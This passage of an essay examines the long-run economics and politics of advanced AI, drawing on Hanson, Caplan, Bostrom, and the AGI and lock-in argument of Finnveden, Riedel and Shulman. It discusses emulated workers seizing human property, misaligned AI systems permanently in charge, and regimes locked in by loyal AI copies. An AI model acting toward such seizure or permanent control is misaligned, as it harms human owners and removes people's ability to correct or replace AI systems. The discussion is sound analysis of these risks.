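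Bostrom concludes that only a singleton, a world with one independent decision-making power at the highest level, could control the process. That power could be a world government, a permanent alliance, a dictator, a very capable AI, or even a moral code that everyone upheld. A singleton would have no outside rivals, so it could give up some growth without being outcompeted. He acknowledges that it could also make an oppressive regime global and permanent.

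### Limits on copying, human owners and the law

Both arguments depend on nobody stopping the copying. A welfare state would have to stop it, because one worker that doubled twenty times would become about a million workers, and paying each $12,000 a year would cost over $12 billion. Hanson agrees that worldwide rules could limit copying, though he thinks they would need strict surveillance. In 1994 he argued that a ban in one country would only move the copying elsewhere, and he preferred to tax copies and compensate people who lost wages. Limits look somewhat easier to enforce now than in his scenario, because only a few factories can make the most advanced chips. That advantage would disappear if anyone could run a capable worker on an old computer.

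Humans could also live well without wages if they owned the capital. Hanson expects them to be comfortable "retirees", because they would initially own everything the new economy grew from. The economist Bryan Caplan, reviewing Hanson's book for Econlib (2016), compares them to foragers and peasants who owned 90 per cent of the industrial world's assets. Such people would not be marginal, even if they never worked. But only people who own capital would benefit, and the poorer half of American households own hardly any shares.

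Human owners would also have to keep their property for a very long time by the standards of the workers. Ems could run so fast that millennia passed for them in one human year. Caplan supposes that each generation of ems has only a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing human property. After about a hundred generations, the chance that one of them has done it is

1 − 0.995^100 ≈ 0.39

or roughly 40 per cent in a single human year. Hanson's defence is that ems would rely on the same courts and banks as humans, so robbing the humans would threaten everyone's property. Younger people today don't rob pensioners for much the same reason. Caplan himself thinks the danger is slight, because the ems that employers chose to copy would be docile.

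Caplan's 0.5 per cent is only an illustration, and the calculation assumes that the risk in each generation is independent of what earlier generations did. If the first fifty generations respected human property, the fifty-first probably would too. But the point about speed is sound, and it also applies to AI systems. A legal system that seems secure over a human lifetime may have to withstand far more attempts to change it than any existing one has.

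Bostrom's argument would also be weaker if courts always protected property, because competitors could then take only what nobody owned yet, such as most of outer space. But Bostrom doubts that the less productive side could keep its property forever, since it could lose it through a coup or a series of small changes to the law. He adds that a world containing people with full lives would benefit everyone who cared about it, so each of them would be tempted to rely on others to support it.

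A further objection is that an AI system's goals need not affect how well it competes. An investor who wants to fund concerts in a thousand years can save as much as one who only wants to grow, and can hire the same AI systems to do the work. Selection would then favour patient investors, including those who value things other than growth. But the investor would have to postpone the concerts for as long as the competition lasted, so the concerts would take place only if the competition eventually ended.

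### Systems that could last almost for ever

Competition might end because one competitor wins. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that AGI would make it possible to build institutions that last for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years. The paper uses "lock-in" to mean an event that greatly reduces the number of possible long-run futures.

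They start with what has brought governments down in the past:

- **Foreign enemies.** Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years. A world government, or a state that was far stronger than all the others, would have no foreign enemies to fear.
- **Death of leaders.** A successor may have other ideas. AI systems need not age, and a regime could keep copies of them in many places.
- **New technology.** Farming favoured hierarchy, and printing helped to spread Protestantism. A regime that was already dominant could absorb such changes or forbid them.
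- **Rebellion.** Many governments fall when their own soldiers desert them. A regime whose soldiers and officials were loyal AI systems would not depend on anyone who might desert.

Ending aging may prolong dictators' rule less than one might expect. An analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if nobody aged.

To last, an institution also has to preserve its original purpose. Written constitutions leave gaps that later generations fill in their own way, but a regime could store an entire AI mind and ask it what the founders would have wanted. Computers can preserve data almost perfectly by keeping several copies and using the version that most of them share. If each copy has a 1 per cent chance of an error at some point, a majority will be wrong about once in 3,400 times with three copies, and about once in two billion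 times with eleven. This assumes that errors happen independently, so the copies would have to be kept far apart to guard against events like a meteor strike.

A perfectly stored mind could still change its views as it learned. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that the regime could start a fresh copy for each important decision, or have many copies vote. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) similarly describes a regime that keeps a snapshot of a perfectly loyal model and continually replaces its workforce with new copies. In an extreme case, the regime could ban any line of thought that might change its values.

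The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that people will learn to give AI systems the goals they intend. Finnveden and his co-authors admit that nobody knows how to do this yet. They reply that if people build powerful AI anyway, misaligned AI systems may end up in charge, and that could be permanent too. They claim only that lock-in is feasible, and they are less sure that it could last for trillions of years than for millions. Holden Karnofsky, who used the idea in his case for the importance of this century, calls his account of it "pretty hand-wavy" in *Weak point in "most important century"* on Cold Takes.

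Abundance could make lock-in more likely, because a very rich regime can both feed people and guard itself, while a poor one has to choose. Lock-in could also happen gradually, with a government paying for a few more decades of security at a time. Even a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of entering a permanent state becomes a 63 per cent chance over a thousand years.

A stable system isn't necessarily a good one. A dictatorship guarded by loyal machines could pay for itself and give no powerful group a reason to overturn it, while its people lived in misery. With no chance of revolt, it might last far longer than a democracy whose policies kept changing. But the same tools could also protect a ban on slavery, or a constitution that only a free vote could change. Finnveden and his co-authors think some stability of this kind may be necessary, because a society that can always change everything can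 also give up its freedom by mistake.

### Which systems could survive their rivals

A planned economy might compete better with rival states than its record with consumers suggests. The Soviet Union was bad at making shoes that people wanted, but it built nuclear weapons and put the first satellite into orbit. Armies want only a few kinds of goods, and planners can find out which ones without prices. A planned economy run by AI could therefore keep up in an arms race while neglecting its citizens, who would have little power to object. It would probably still fall behind in the long run if growth depended on inventions that the planners did not think to fund.

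A commons is the most fragile of these arrangements when states are rivals. The English commons disappeared even though their grass had not run out, and a shared data centre would depend just as much on the government leaving it alone. Commons could work well inside a larger state that protected them. They could work worldwide only if the great powers agreed to them, and there would then be few rivals left.

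Unregulated competition could easily end itself, even though it seems likely to last because it rewards whatever grows fastest. One company or country might win outright, or the strongest might form the permanent alliance that Bostrom describes. Until then, the owners of the most capable machines would have good reason to overturn any law that held them back, so the system would fail the test of giving no powerful group a motive to destroy it. Even if competition continued, the people living under it might not survive.

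Whether private ownership with redistribution would last depends on how much the redistribution slows growth. If capital is worth two and a half times yearly output and does not wear out, a country that invests half its output grows by 0.5 ÷ 2.5, or 20 per cent a year. If a neighbour of the same initial size takes a tenth of its output away from investment and pays it to citizens, it invests 40 per cent and grows by 16 per cent a year. The first country's economy would be twice as large as the neighbour's after about twenty years.

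That disadvantage is serious, but it shrinks if the payment stays the same size while output grows. A dividend that takes only 1 per cent of output would leave the neighbour growing by 19.6 per cent a year, and its rival would need about two centuries to become twice as large. If the tax fell on the owners' personal spending rather than their investment, the dividend need not slow growth at all. The most dangerous period is therefore probably the beginning, when paying everyone a decent income still takes a large share of output.

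A country can survive without matching its rivals in size. Luxembourg has lived beside much larger neighbours for generations, and Costa Rica has had no army since 1948, though both have benefited from powerful friends and a fairly peaceful international order. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that countries might use AI to make commitments they could not take back, such as promising to retaliate against any attack with weapons of mass destruction. If such promises deterred attackers, a country that was generous to its citizens could survive even if it were smaller than its rivals. If AI gave attackers the advantage, even a small lead could be decisive, and a country that wanted to keep paying its citizens would need its rivals to accept similar limits.
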